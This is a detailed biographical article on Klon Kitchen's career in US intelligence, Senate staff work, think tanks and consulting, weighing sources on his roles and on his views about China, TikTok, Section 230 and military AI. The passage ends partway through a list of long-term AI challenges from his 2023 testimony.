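# Klon Kitchen: career in intelligence, the Senate, think tanks and consulting

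## Intelligence work and Senate staff, to 2018

Klon Kitchen is an American national security specialist who writes and advises on technology, China and artificial intelligence. He worked in US intelligence for more than 15 years and then became national security adviser to Ben Sasse, a Republican senator from Nebraska. In January 2018 he moved to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, where he led technology policy. He became a fellow of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another Washington think tank, in 2021. In 2023 he joined Beacon Global Strategies, a consultancy that advises clients on government policy and political risk.

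Most of the public detail about Kitchen's career before 2018 comes from short profiles published by his employers and hosts. The profiles agree on most points, but they probably share a source, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The Federalist Society, a conservative legal association, notes on its page about Kitchen that such biographies are usually supplied by their subjects and that it does not edit them. Official records add a good deal about his Senate years but almost nothing about his intelligence years.

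### Intelligence posts

The intelligence community is the US government agencies that collect and analyse intelligence, and the Director of National Intelligence coordinates them. George Mason University's *Klon Kitchen*, a profile from his time at AEI, has the fullest list of his jobs in the intelligence community.

At the Defense Intelligence Agency, Kitchen was the lead analyst on al Qaeda's senior leadership. The agency is part of the Defense Department and supplies commanders and officials with intelligence on foreign forces and other threats to US troops. Its analysts piece together what other people have collected, from intercepts, informants or captured documents, and write it up for those who have to act on it.

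He was also a senior program assessment officer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which helps the director set priorities for the intelligence agencies and assemble their common budget. George Mason does not describe the job, though the title suggests he judged whether particular intelligence programmes were worth their money. The university also places the post "in the Office of the Director of Central Intelligence". The Director of Central Intelligence ran the CIA and oversaw the other agencies until the first Director of National Intelligence took over in 2005, so either Kitchen's job spanned the changeover or someone got the office's name wrong.

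Kitchen's remaining two posts both involved the National Counterterrorism Center, the part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that pools the government's reporting on terrorism and draws up counterterrorism plans. He worked on cyber strategy at the center and also held its chair at National Defense University, the Defense Department's university for senior officers and civilian officials. Such a chair is usually a faculty seat for an agency's representative, who teaches and maintains the link between the two institutions, rather than an endowed professorship.

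None of the profiles dates these jobs. The counterterrorism center opened in 2004 and the director's office in 2005, so Kitchen cannot have worked at either before then. Sasse entered the Senate in January 2015, and Kitchen had left his staff by 12 January 2018. If Kitchen went straight to the Senate after more than 15 years in intelligence, he must have started by about 2002.

Goldberg and Kitchen (2023) discussed artificial intelligence in *Part Klon, Part Machine*, a long interview on Jonah Goldberg's podcast *The Remnant*. The summary from The Dispatch, which publishes the podcast, covers how AI works and whether machines will replace workers, but does not mention Kitchen's government years.

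Sources also differ slightly on how long he served. *Klon Kitchen*, his author page on the national security law website Lawfare, describes him as a 15-year veteran. *Heritage Welcomes Cyber/Technology Expert Klon Kitchen to Davis Institute* (2018), the Heritage Foundation's announcement of his hiring, includes a statement from its vice president James Carafano crediting Kitchen with two decades in intelligence, "including several years" at the CIA. The difference in years may just be rounding. The CIA service is harder to confirm, since George Mason, Beacon and Heritage's own staff page all omit it, and the closest thing to a second mention is the reference to the Director of Central Intelligence. Heritage's staff page does list covert action among his fields, along with counterterrorism, cyber issues and counterproliferation (stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction). A standing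 presidential order normally assigns covert action to the CIA, so this would be consistent with his having worked there, but it doesn't prove that he did, because people from other agencies also work on such operations.

According to the same page, Kitchen deployed to multiple combat zones. He holds two medals for civilians, one for combat support and one for expeditionary service, and a special commendation from the head of Joint Special Operations Command, the headquarters for the military's most secretive units. Beacon Global Strategies (2023) repeated the list in the press release announcing his hiring. Neither employer has said when or where he earned the honours.

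Kitchen's first degree is a BA in biblical studies from Bryan College, a Christian college in Tennessee. He also has two qualifications from National Defense University, where he held the chair: an MA in strategy and security studies from its College of International Security Affairs, and a diploma in security strategy and irregular warfare from its National War College. George Mason gives no years for any of them.

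### Sasse's office and the banking subcommittee

Kitchen held two jobs in the Senate, as an adviser in a senator's personal office and as a subcommittee staff director. A personal-office adviser works for one senator and does whatever that senator needs, such as preparing briefings before votes, drafting bills and speeches, and meeting with officials. A subcommittee staff director runs the subcommittee's staff and prepares its hearings and legislation, which involves choosing topics, finding witnesses and dealing with the other party's aides. One person can do both jobs when the senator chairs the subcommittee.

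The only real description of Kitchen's work for Sasse is on Heritage's staff page. He was the senator's primary adviser on foreign policy and national security, managed his foreign policy and defence staff, and guided the "execution of key legislative priorities", which the page does not specify.

The second job was with the Subcommittee on National Security and International Trade and Finance, one of five under the Senate Banking Committee. Its name suggests more about defence than its remit contains. The Congressional Record's *Subcommittee Membership and Subcommittee Jurisdiction* (2017) sets out the list that the committee approved on 24 January 2017:

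- export promotion, export financing and export controls, the rules on which goods and technologies companies may sell abroad;
- international economic policy, and international financial and development institutions;
- the Export-Import Bank, which helps foreign buyers pay for American goods, and two trade offices in the Commerce Department;
- the Defense Production Act, under which the president can direct private industry to meet defence needs.

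Sasse chaired the subcommittee, with the Indiana Democrat Joe Donnelly as the senior minority member and seven other senators. In the previous Congress, of 2015 and 2016, the Senate Banking Committee listed him as an ordinary member under the chairman, Mark Kirk of Illinois. The majority's staff director works for the chair, so Kitchen can hardly have held that title before January 2017. He had gone to Heritage by 12 January 2018, so he was staff director for a year at most.

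The Senate Banking Committee's *Legislative Calendar* for 2017 and 2018 lists two hearings by Sasse's subcommittee. The second, on how criminal organisations launder money, took place in June 2018, after Kitchen had left. Of the other four subcommittees, one held a single hearing and three held none. Mike Crapo of Idaho, the committee's chairman, kept most of the business in the full committee. Under the January 2017 rules, only the full committee could mark up a bill (amend it and vote on whether to send it on), so a subcommittee staff director had few formal proceedings to prepare other than hearings.

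The one hearing that falls within Kitchen's time took place on 10 May 2017. It examined whether secondary sanctions on Chinese institutions would help to constrain North Korea, according to the notice for the Senate Banking Committee's *Secondary Sanctions Against Chinese Institutions* (2017). Ordinary sanctions bar Americans from dealing with a target, while secondary sanctions threaten to cut off foreigners who deal with it from the American financial system. Here the foreigners were Chinese banks and companies that did business with North Korea. The subcommittee called two former Treasury officials, Adam Szubin and Juan Zarate, who had worked on sanctions and terrorist finance. Zarate (2017), in *Secondary Sanctions Against Chinese Institutions*, told the senators that the need to press North Korea was urgent.

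When Crapo opened a full committee session on North Korea that September, he thanked Sasse and Donnelly for the May hearing and argued that any real easing of the nuclear threat would require the United States to reassess its relationship with China (Senate Banking Committee, 2017). In November the full committee took up a bill on banking restrictions against North Korea. A staff director would ordinarily have prepared the May hearing, and the subject fits Kitchen's background, but none of these records connects him with the hearing or the bill.

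His name is also missing from the committee's staff list for that Congress, although the list includes people who left partway through. He may still have been staff director, because aides who serve a subcommittee chair often stay on the senator's own payroll, and the list may cover only the full committee's own employees. The evidence for his title therefore comes from the profiles, which at least agree on it and fit the dates of Sasse's chairmanship.

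### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

The largest claim about Kitchen's Senate years concerns the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to propose a US strategy for defence against major cyberattacks. According to George Mason's profile and Beacon Global Strategies' 2023 press release, he "worked on the creation" of the commission. Beacon's current profile, *Klon Kitchen*, instead credits him with "a pivotal role" in the commission itself, "crafting the strategic blueprint for America's cyber defense", and the Federalist Society's page carries the same text. The stronger wording therefore appeared some time after February 2023. Aspen Digital's *Klon Kitchen* keeps the more modest wording, even though it already describes him as a managing director at Beacon.

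The idea for the commission came from Sasse, or at least he championed it publicly. In a Senate speech on 13 June 2018, *National Defense Authorization Bill* (Sasse 2018), he complained that the United States had gone thirty years without a doctrine for cyber war and said he had pressed for a strategic plan since he arrived in January 2015. His model was Project Solarium of 1953, in which President Eisenhower sent three teams of experts to the National War College for six weeks to work out rival strategies for the nuclear age. The exercise led to a directive, NSC 162/2, which Sasse said guided American policy for decades. He wanted a similar exercise for cyberspace, run by a small group with a deadline of 1 September 2019 and the freedom to rethink the whole bureaucracy.

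The proposal was part of the annual defence bill. According to Nextgov's *Defense bill requires cyber warfare doctrine* (2018), Sasse "championed the amendment", and the final text of late July included it. The president signed the bill on 13 August 2018, and section 1652 established the commission, as senators recalled in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 116-458*. When the bill was signed, Kitchen had been at Heritage for seven months, and he had left Sasse's staff at least five months before the speech.

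The modest version of the claim could still be true. Work on a bill starts long before anyone gives a speech about it, and Sasse was campaigning for a cyber plan throughout the time Kitchen could have worked in his office. A senator's chief adviser on national security would be the obvious person to turn a complaint about missing doctrine into a proposal. Sasse's speech doesn't mention Kitchen, but this means little because senators seldom name their aides on the floor. However, there is no sign that the specific idea of a Solarium-style commission existed by the end of 2017. If it did, "worked on the creation" is probably fair. If Sasse's office came up with it in the spring of 2018, Kitchen could only have helped from outside, and the profiles, which list the commission alongside his work for Sasse, would be misleading about the timing.

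The later version has a more serious problem, because the commission did its work well after he left the Senate. Knapp described its state in autumn 2018 in *The US cyberspace commission is taking shape … slowly*. The commission was to have 14 members. Four were senior officials from intelligence, homeland security, defence and the FBI, and the party leaders in Congress would choose the other ten: four legislators and six people from outside. On 25 September Nancy Pelosi, then the House minority leader, named the first two, and the other leaders had yet to announce theirs.

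The commission began work in 2019 under two chairmen, Senator Angus King of Maine and Representative Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin, who announced their roles in The Hill's *Sen King, Rep Gallagher to chair bipartisan commission*. The Senate majority leader, Mitch McConnell, appointed Sasse to one of the seats, according to Sasse's page at the Cyberspace Solarium Commission. Mark Montgomery, a former policy director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, ran the staff as executive director. The report, presumably the "strategic blueprint" mentioned in Beacon's profile, came out in 2020. That summer FCW (2020), a magazine on government technology, reported that the commission's legislators had put forward dozens of amendments to the next defence bill to carry out its proposals.

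Kitchen was at Heritage throughout this period. As an outside expert he could have filled one of the six civilian seats, but he is not among the members listed in ExecutiveGov's *New Commission Established to Recommend on National Cyber Policy, Strategy* or in the partial list at LittleSis, a database of people in power. Neither his former nor his present employers have described him as a commissioner or a member of the commission's staff, which they would surely have done if he had been one. He may have advised the commission informally, as many people in Washington think tanks did with commissions of this kind, which would be a real contribution but much less than crafting the blueprint.

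The dates therefore better support Beacon's own wording from February 2023. A 2017 draft of the amendment, or a letter about it from Sasse's office, would largely confirm that wording.

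## Technology policy at the Heritage Foundation, 2018 to 2021

The Heritage Foundation hired Kitchen as its first senior fellow for technology, national security and science policy. According to the biography on his IMDb page, he was to run Heritage's first "enterprise-wide" technology effort and do his own research on AI, autonomous weapons, space and intelligence. In March 2020 The Washington Post added him to its Technology 202 Network, a panel of experts who answered regular surveys on technology questions, according to Heritage's announcement, *Klon Kitchen Joins Washington Post's "Network" Tech Group* (2020).

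On 11 May 2020 the Heritage Foundation (2020) announced a Center for Technology Policy, with Kitchen as its first director. The center belonged to the Davis Institute, Heritage's national security and foreign policy arm, where he already worked. It covered global technological competition, national and homeland security, and the social, legal and economic effects of technology in the United States. Kay Coles James, Heritage's president, said its subjects included the protection of personal data and the ethical use of AI.

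The center had the same stated principles as Heritage: free enterprise, limited government, individual freedom, traditional American values and a strong defence. These often conflict in technology policy. For example, the government interferes in a market if it keeps a Chinese supplier out of American networks or tells Facebook which posts to keep. Much of Kitchen's writing at Heritage is about when the government should interfere and how far it should go.

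### Quantum science and 5G

In *Quantum Science and National Security*, published in February 2019, Kitchen urged policymakers to prepare for technologies that he admitted might never arrive. An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can hold a combination of both values (superposition) and can share a linked state, so that measuring one determines the others (entanglement). These properties could make a quantum computer exponentially faster than any conventional machine at certain problems.

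Kitchen was most worried about encryption. He wrote that a full-scale quantum computer might almost instantly break a cipher that would take the best supercomputer more than a billion years. Quantum sensors might let military forces detect stealth aircraft or navigate without satellites. Quantum encryption keys could reveal an eavesdropper, although the messages themselves would still travel over ordinary lines.

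His evidence on quantum computing was uneven. He cited Google's report that a D-Wave machine had run an algorithm 100 million times faster than a conventional computer, then turned directly to codebreaking. But the D-Wave was an annealer, a type of machine Kitchen himself said works only on a specific function, so its speed is poor evidence that a codebreaking machine was close. He was more careful about the engineering, noting that small disturbances ruin a qubit's calculations and that correcting the errors takes far more stable qubits than anyone could then build.

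Kitchen thought China and the United States were well ahead of other countries. China was reportedly spending $10 billion on a national quantum laboratory and in 2017 had filed twice as many quantum-computing patent applications as the United States. The US government had just committed $1.275 billion over five years, but private companies did most of the work. Kitchen preferred this arrangement but conceded that companies may neglect difficult basic research that doesn't pay soon enough.

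Most of his recommendations therefore called for gathering information, and he warned against "knee-jerk" spending. He wanted a yearly assessment of American and foreign quantum capabilities, an inventory of every federal quantum programme, and a list of "must wins" that the government would support even without a commercial market. He also asked Congress to examine whether the government could speed up its work on quantum-resistant encryption, which was tentatively scheduled to run past 2034. To protect American research, he proposed stronger patents and sanctions on those who steal it.

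Two months later he wrote about 5G, the fifth generation of wireless networks, in *The U.S. Must Treat China as a National Security Threat to 5G* (2019). China follows a policy of "civil-military fusion", which joins civilian industry to the armed forces, and Kitchen called the equipment maker Huawei the prototype of this policy. Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence and gives the security services access to any server in the country. Kitchen argued that it therefore didn't matter whether a particular company wanted to spy. He said the United States had to assume that Beijing would exploit any data Chinese companies collected and held on Chinese servers, and should keep state-controlled Chinese companies out of its 5G networks.

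Kitchen was just as firm that the government should not build the network itself. A leaked White House draft had included that option, under which private carriers would lease access. Susan Crawford, a Harvard professor, favoured a nationalised network because America lacked fibre-optic cable. Nearly 80% of Chinese broadband users had fibre, compared with about 25% of Americans. Kitchen accepted the gap but denied that it gave China a general lead in innovation, and he cited Amtrak and the Postal Service as warnings against government-run businesses. Those comparisons are weak because private companies would still have served the customers under the leaked plan.

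He made five recommendations to the administration:

- share warnings about Chinese equipment with industry in unclassified form;
- tell companies and allies which laws and business practices would disqualify a supplier;
- block foreign technology that makes critical infrastructure vulnerable or gives hostile states a way into American data;
- have the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, block companies with a record of insecure products;
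- prepare the military and intelligence agencies to operate over networks that hostile states own.

To support the last point, he predicted that China would develop and manage "the vast majority" of the world's networks. By his own figures, though, Huawei had about 30% of the global mobile market and might win up to half of the 5G market. The advice is still sound at these lower figures, because American forces would have to use Chinese-built networks in many countries.

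Kitchen's biography lists AI first among his research interests, but Heritage's lists of his work from August 2018 to January 2021 include no research report on AI. They do include a May 2020 video on why China's AI plans should worry Americans and a short commentary on Google's AI ethics council.

### The TikTok hearing

Kitchen spoke about military AI in the Senate on 5 November 2019. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked whether pictures of American service members, from social media or hacked government files, could help China train autonomous weapons. "Absolutely," Kitchen replied, according to The Sociable's *China is building database on vulnerabilities of hundreds of millions of Americans*. He said critics had called some Chinese image recognition too "Sino-centric" to work well in Western settings, and that such pictures would help fix this.

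Hawley was chairing a hearing of the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Terrorism. Its main targets were Apple and TikTok, the short-video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, and both declined to send witnesses. Two senators had already called TikTok a potential counterintelligence threat in October, and a government panel had begun to review ByteDance's purchase of Musical.ly, an app it had merged into TikTok, as Brody and Stoller reported in *Apple, TikTok faulted by US Republican senator over China ties* (2019).

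Kitchen's written statement, *Cybersecurity Threats to Corporate and Personal Data* (2019), covers cybercrime, ransomware and the theft of American technology, but does not mention TikTok. Much of the passage on China, including all five recommendations, comes almost word for word from the 5G paper. The new material concerns a Chinese cybersecurity law due in January 2020. Kitchen told the senators that every company in China, including foreign ones, would have to arrange its networks so that the government could reach all the data on them. He said that encryption that kept the government out would become illegal, and that there would be "no trade secrets" and "no exemptions."

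Kitchen did not name this law or cite a source for what it required, though he footnoted most of his other claims. Another witness, Kara Frederick of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also expected that Chinese officials would not need to make a formal request for access. William Carter of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who also testified, was more guarded. He said that companies might have to give nearly unfettered access "if asked", The Sociable reported. A company that is asked for access at least knows about the demand and may be able to resist it.

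During questioning, Hawley argued that ByteDance, as a Chinese company, must assist state intelligence under a 2017 law, so Beijing could order it to collect Americans' data from TikTok and hand it over. Kitchen called this "without a doubt true", according to Multichannel News' *Hawley Rakes TikTok, Apple Over Cybersecurity Coals*. When Hawley asked how the United States could make sure that Chinese apps weren't sending data to China, Kitchen answered, "I'm not sure we can."

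He was also harsh about Apple, which stored Chinese customers' data in China along with the keys to decrypt it. He said China imprisoned, tortured and killed dissidents and religious minorities, and was using "compliant companies to do this at scale". Thirteen days later Hawley introduced a bill to restrict the flow of sensitive data to China. *Senator Hawley Introduces Bill to Address National Security Concerns* (2019), from his office, cited the experts' testimony about both companies.

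TikTok (2019) had already answered the main charge on 24 October, stating that it stored American users' data in the United States, with a backup in Singapore, and that none of its data was subject to Chinese law. Vanessa Pappas, general manager of TikTok US, repeated the point about storage on the day of the hearing. In *Explaining TikTok's approach in the US* (2019), Pappas added that an independent audit had confirmed where the data was stored and that a team in California led the moderation of American content.

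This reply addresses only part of the argument. Kitchen's written conclusion was about data on Chinese servers, and TikTok kept its American data elsewhere. But storing data in the United States doesn't prevent remote access from Beijing, which depends on who controls the company's accounts and software. The claim about moderation was also open to doubt. Brody and Stoller noted that former employees had told The Washington Post that Chinese managers often made content decisions as recently as that spring. However, in his statement and reported answers, Kitchen cited no case in which Beijing had taken American users' data from TikTok.

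He made the argument to a much larger audience on "60 Minutes" in November 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok to an American buyer. In CBS News' *Is TikTok a harmless app or a threat to U.S. security?*, he asked viewers to imagine that China had placed 100 million sensors around the country, each copying personal details from the phone of any American who walked past. "Well, that's precisely what TikTok is," he said. The comparison is inexact because TikTok's users choose to install it. Frederick, whom CBS also interviewed, acknowledged that many apps build equally detailed profiles of their users, so the difference was TikTok's owner in Beijing.

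Pappas, by then TikTok's interim chief executive, told CBS News that China had never asked for the data and that the answer would be "an emphatic, 'No.'" Kitchen responded that Beijing didn't need to ask, because Chinese law made companies build their networks to give it access. That argument applies to networks in China, where TikTok said it did not operate. Better support for his conclusion came from Pappas, who confirmed reporting directly to ByteDance's Chinese founder and said that some of the engineers were in China.

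In the broadcast, CBS also called Kitchen a "former CIA officer". This agrees with Carafano's statement when Heritage hired him, but CBS may have taken the description from Heritage or from Kitchen.

### Conservatives and the technology companies

Republicans agreed in opposing Chinese companies but disagreed about how to treat American ones. Many conservatives believed that Google, Facebook and Twitter suppressed their views. Some held that private companies could run their services as they liked and that competition was the best remedy for bias. Others wanted the government to break the companies up, regulate them as public utilities or remove their protection from lawsuits.

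In March 2019 Google named James, Kitchen's boss at Heritage, to an eight-member AI ethics council, and on 1 April a group of Google employees demanded her removal over what they called anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ and anti-immigrant views, Fortune (2019) reported. Google dissolved the council just over a week after forming it, according to KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*. Kitchen defended James in *If Google Had Listened to a Conservative* (2019), writing that the employees' petition "grossly misrepresented" her.

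None of this satisfied Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News host, who attacked Heritage on air for siding with technology companies. The Western Journal's *Tucker Carlson Clashes with Conservative Think Tank Heritage Foundation over Big Tech* describes the dispute. Carlson objected to a Heritage paper that recommended free enterprise as the remedy for online bias. He complained that it repeated a trade association's language, suggested that lobbyists might have written it, and pointed out that Google had given Heritage money. Heritage denied copying anyone and accused him of smearing one of its scholars, whom it did not name. That scholar was probably not Kitchen, because the paper isn't in Heritage's lists of his work.

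Kitchen debated the right's response to the companies on episode 22 of Enjeti and Kosloff's Hudson Institute podcast, *The Realignment*, but his position is clearest in his paper *Section 230*, published on 27 October 2020. Section 230 is the part of a 1996 law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Congress passed it after a court held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's defamatory comments because Prodigy had tried to filter its pages. The law removed that penalty for moderating. It also protects companies that remove, in good faith, material they consider obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable".

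Kitchen wanted to keep the law but narrow it, and he made seven proposals. He said Congress should define "good faith", delete "otherwise objectionable", and clarify when labelling or editing a post makes a company its publisher. It should also state that the law gives no protection from rules on terrorism, child abuse and cyberstalking, and withdraw protection from sites that deliberately promote crime. It should not make protection depend on giving the police access to encrypted data. The law should expire every seven years unless Congress renews it.

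He rejected the case for treating the companies as public utilities, since they had competitors and no government-granted monopoly. He set antitrust action aside as a separate question, but thought people often proposed both measures out of political grievance. He also warned that badly drafted changes might lead companies to stop moderating, or to remove far more, including conservative posts. His second proposal could also lead companies to moderate less. Without "otherwise objectionable", a company would lose that clause's protection when it removed spam or a medical hoax, so it might leave them up. Kitchen thought that immunity is a privilege and that losing it is not a punishment. This is a fair point about what companies deserve, but it doesn't address whether they would leave more harmful material up.

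After the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, Facebook and Twitter banned President Trump, and Apple, Google and Amazon cut off Parler, a social network popular with conservatives. Kitchen discussed the bans in *What You Need to Know About Big Tech's Crackdown on Trump, Parler* (Allen, 2021), an interview for The Daily Signal, which was a Heritage publication at the time. He called the companies hypocrites for leaving up posts by Iran's supreme leader, but said that Facebook could choose its users just as Heritage chose what went on its website. He advised conservatives not to give the companies "golden justifications" for acting against them.

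On Parler, Kitchen mostly sided with Apple and Google. Parler did not moderate violent content and had no way for users to report it, so it broke the app stores' rules. He compared the situation to al-Qaeda using an app to plan an attack while Apple and Google knowingly kept offering the app, and told Allen that the companies would face "very real legal liabilities". This is hard to reconcile with his October paper, in which he complained that courts had read Section 230 as a very broad shield. The shield does not cover federal criminal law, but he didn't explain how that law would have applied to an app store. His simpler point, that Parler broke the companies' rules, is stronger. He still thought the status quo was "probably unsustainable" and wanted narrowly targeted reform.

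### Donations and departure

Carlson was right that Heritage had taken money from Google. A Heritage spokesperson told Axios that by 2021 Google had given $1.55 million and Facebook $275,000 (*Heritage Foundation turned down six-figure tech donations*). In October 2020 James refused a further $225,000 from Google and said that Heritage would return $150,000 to Facebook. Together, the two sums were only about 0.4% of the more than $87 million that Heritage had received in contributions in 2019.

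James dated her letters 29 October, two days after Kitchen's Section 230 paper. She accused both companies of suppressing conservative speech. She also wrote that Heritage was reviewing proposals on antitrust and liability and did not want anyone to think a donation had influenced its conclusions, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Heritage President Kay C. James Signs Pledge Rejecting Big Tech Money* (2021). Kitchen's paper was presumably part of that review. But neither Heritage nor Axios mentions him in connection with the donations, and there is no evidence he had a say in the decision.

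He left Heritage in early 2021. He was still director in the interview of 12 January, and the newest item on his Heritage staff page is dated 14 January. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank, introduced him as an AEI expert in its podcast *The Political Debate Over Section 230, With Klon Kitchen*, which Goodpods dates to 3 March. Heritage later took a harder line on technology companies. In February 2022 it published "Combating Big Tech's Totalitarianism" by Frederick, who had joined its staff, as Reason noted in *The Heritage Foundation Wants To Break the Internet*. A disagreement over that shift could explain why Kitchen left, but neither he nor Heritage has publicly given a reason.

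## The American Enterprise Institute and Beacon Global Strategies, since 2021

Kitchen joined AEI between mid-January and early March 2021. Goldberg described him as a "newly minted AEI fellow" in *Kitchen Sync Realism*, an undated episode of *The Remnant*.

His first title at AEI was resident fellow, according to his biography at The National Interest, a foreign policy magazine. He then became a senior fellow, the title on his author pages at Defense One and Lawfare, though none of these biographies gives the date of the promotion. By February 2023 he was a nonresident senior fellow, meaning he was still affiliated with AEI but did not work there full time. That change probably came with his move to Beacon.

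George Mason University's National Security Institute listed Kitchen as a visiting fellow in 2023 and as a senior fellow of its Cyber and Tech Center in 2024.

### The Kitchen Sync

Kitchen had been writing his newsletter, The Kitchen Sync, informally for several years when he moved it to Substack in February 2021. In *The Kitchen Sync is on Substack!* (2021), he said his subscribers included policymakers, intelligence leaders and company executives. He promised everyone a free briefing on Mondays, and said paying readers would eventually get a Friday discussion thread and longer "deep dives".

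The archived issues of his newsletter, which he later renamed *The Current*, were mostly about hacking, China and the chip industry. In spring 2021 he covered the Hafnium attack on Microsoft's Exchange email software, the global chip shortage and the EU's first steps to regulate AI. He asked readers whether the United States should ban data sales to "unfriendly" governments, and examined in depth Chinese companies' assurances about data. According to The Dispatch's list of his work, early in 2022 he explained the transformer, the model design behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November.

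In March 2022 he took the newsletter to The Dispatch, a conservative media company that Goldberg had co-founded. He wrote in *An Important Update* that the move was "all about impact" and would bring him tens of thousands of readers. He continued to campaign against TikTok. The show notes for The Remnant's *Secret Agent Klon* (2022) include his article "Ban TikTok Now", and he ended his last issue of The Current with the postscript "Ban TikTok!"

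While at AEI he also wrote "Pull US AI Research Out of China" with Bill Drexel for Defense One, a defence news site. They accepted that international scientific collaboration is generally good, but objected to collaboration that helps a "despotic superpower" oppress people at home and act aggressively abroad. They proposed that American organisations stop doing AI research in China.

The case depends on how easily Chinese authorities can use civilian research for their own purposes. If they can do so freely, as Kitchen argued in his 2019 paper on 5G, good intentions at a laboratory don't matter much. But leaving also has a drawback, because Chinese researchers who lose an American employer may go to work for a Chinese one.

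### Beacon Global Strategies

Beacon Global Strategies announced on 2 February 2023 that Kitchen had joined as a managing director and would lead its Global Technology Policy Practice. The firm was founded in 2013. The National Security Institute's *Meet the Team* names Jeremy Bash as Beacon's founder. Bash had been chief of staff to Leon Panetta at the CIA and then at the Defense Department.

Beacon sells advice on national security policy, political risk and doing business with the government. It helps defence companies of all sizes win sales in the United States and abroad. Its intelligence and space work also includes sales strategy and advice on transactions, according to *Practice Areas*. Kitchen's practice serves companies whose work on advanced technology could suffer from new rules or political shifts.

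Beacon's home page describes its clients by industry but does not name them. Kitchen made the most specific public statement about his own clients when he told his newsletter readers that he would be "advising and representing, among others, several technology companies", which he did not name.

### The House testimony of July 2023

On 18 July 2023, five months after joining Beacon, Kitchen testified on military AI before a House Armed Services subcommittee chaired by Mike Gallagher, who had also co-chaired the Cyberspace Solarium Commission. The other witnesses were Alexandr Wang, chief executive of Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor that prepares data for AI systems, and Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an ethicist at the AI company DataRobot.

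In his written statement, *AI Is a National Security Lifeline* (2023), Kitchen compared the United States and China on algorithms, data and hardware. He wrote that a year earlier he would have put the United States ahead in algorithms and China ahead in data. He would have called hardware a "jump ball", because American companies designed the best chips but factories "deep within China's sphere of influence" made most of them. He now thought that generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content, might be shifting the contest in America's favour.

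On algorithms, he pointed to American computer science and the country's appeal to foreign talent. On hardware, he relied on the export controls the United States had imposed on advanced chips in October 2022. He said more could be done and that "limiting Chinese cloud services would be an excellent next step".

He didn't explain the cloud proposal, but he raised it while discussing China's access to chips, so he probably meant limiting Chinese companies' ability to rent time on restricted chips in foreign data centres. A company that can't buy such a chip may still be able to rent time on one, and a limit on rentals would close that gap. He could also have meant keeping Chinese cloud providers out of other countries' markets.

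Gallagher asked about another gap in the controls, which let Chinese buyers obtain chips just below the most advanced ones. Kitchen replied that the October rules were a first round and that he had "high confidence" officials and industry would find the right way to tighten them. Wang was more worried and cited reports that ByteDance and other Chinese companies had already bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips that year.

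Kitchen's argument about data was the weakest of the three. China's people and economy produced vast amounts of data, and the Communist Party could see all of it. But many new models were trained on the open internet, which might make this private data less valuable. He also hoped that censorship and repression would "compromise or bias" the data China collected and so hold back its AI. Wang went further, telling the subcommittee that Beijing would hesitate to invest in language models because they are hard to censor. Yet he had said in his opening remarks that China had launched more than 79 of them since 2020.

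Chinese developers have since come much closer to the frontier than Kitchen hoped, though he had not made a forecast and American companies still lead. But his two points about data conflict. If models can learn from the open internet, Chinese developers can use it too, and the censorship of data within China matters less.

He conceded more when Ro Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked what data military AI needs. Wang said that the Defense Department generated 22 terabytes a day, far more than China's armed forces, but wasted most of it. Kitchen "completely" agreed that for tactical uses, well-organised military data would make the difference. In his opening remarks he had suggested that synthetic data, which AI systems generate for training other systems, could reduce China's advantage. He now called this partly "aspirational" and said that such data would only supplement military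 data. On this account, the American advantage in military data depended on whether the Pentagon could collect and label what it already had.

Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, worried that American universities were training Chinese AI researchers who would then go home. Kitchen acknowledged some risk, but cited research from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology finding that the vast majority stay in the United States or elsewhere in the West. He thought the danger was much smaller than that from the data Americans were "just kind of giving away" through commercial data sales and TikTok. As he had at the 2019 Senate hearing, he said Chinese law gave the Communist Party access to everything TikTok collected, and again he cited no case in which the Party had used that access.

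He also argued that AI could pay for a stronger military, citing an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI might add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the global economy. Only part of that growth would be in the United States, however, and it would strengthen the armed forces only if Congress spent the proceeds on them.

### Europe's AI Act

Much of Kitchen's written statement is about allies. He argued that allied forces can fight together only if their AI systems work together, and that this requires compatible regulation because private companies build most of the technology. He told Gallagher that military interoperability would be "predicated on regulatory interoperability".

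By that standard, he thought the European Union was heading the wrong way. He called its proposed AI Act "overly prescriptive", said compliance costs would fall hardest on small companies, and cited a letter in which more than 150 European companies warned that the Act could drive innovative firms abroad. He also criticised EU efforts to keep data in Europe. In his spoken answers he went further, saying that the EU seemed to have decided to constrain American technology companies to build up its own.

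The letter is useful evidence because the signatories were European and had no obvious reason to protect American rivals. But companies usually oppose rules that cost them money, and Kitchen gave no example of an allied military system that the Act would block. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, so his argument depends on civilian rules slowing European companies and leaving European forces with weaker technology to buy. He did not show that this would happen, though it could.

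### Near-term dangers and long-term challenges

Kitchen expected the first serious harm from generative AI to come from cyberattacks and disinformation. Attackers could use it to find and exploit weaknesses faster, run many attacks at once and adapt when defenders responded. They could also create convincing phishing emails or fake videos tailored to particular people. The same tools would let almost anyone produce political falsehoods cheaply, aim them at voters' existing beliefs and damage trust in elections. He proposed general remedies: AI-assisted defences, fact-checking, media literacy, and cooperation between governments and companies.

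When Pat Fallon, a Texas Republican, asked about ransomware, Kitchen said the war in Ukraine had kept it down because the Russian government had redirected criminal groups to attack Ukraine and other targets. He expected ransomware to surge when the war slowed, and generative AI to make it worse. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, asked what kept him up at night about military AI. He said he worried less about any particular weapon than about "a simply more effective and efficient enemy" whose supply chains and back offices ran better.

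For the longer term, he described four challenges in his written statement:

- AI will produce knowledge faster than people can check and interpret it.
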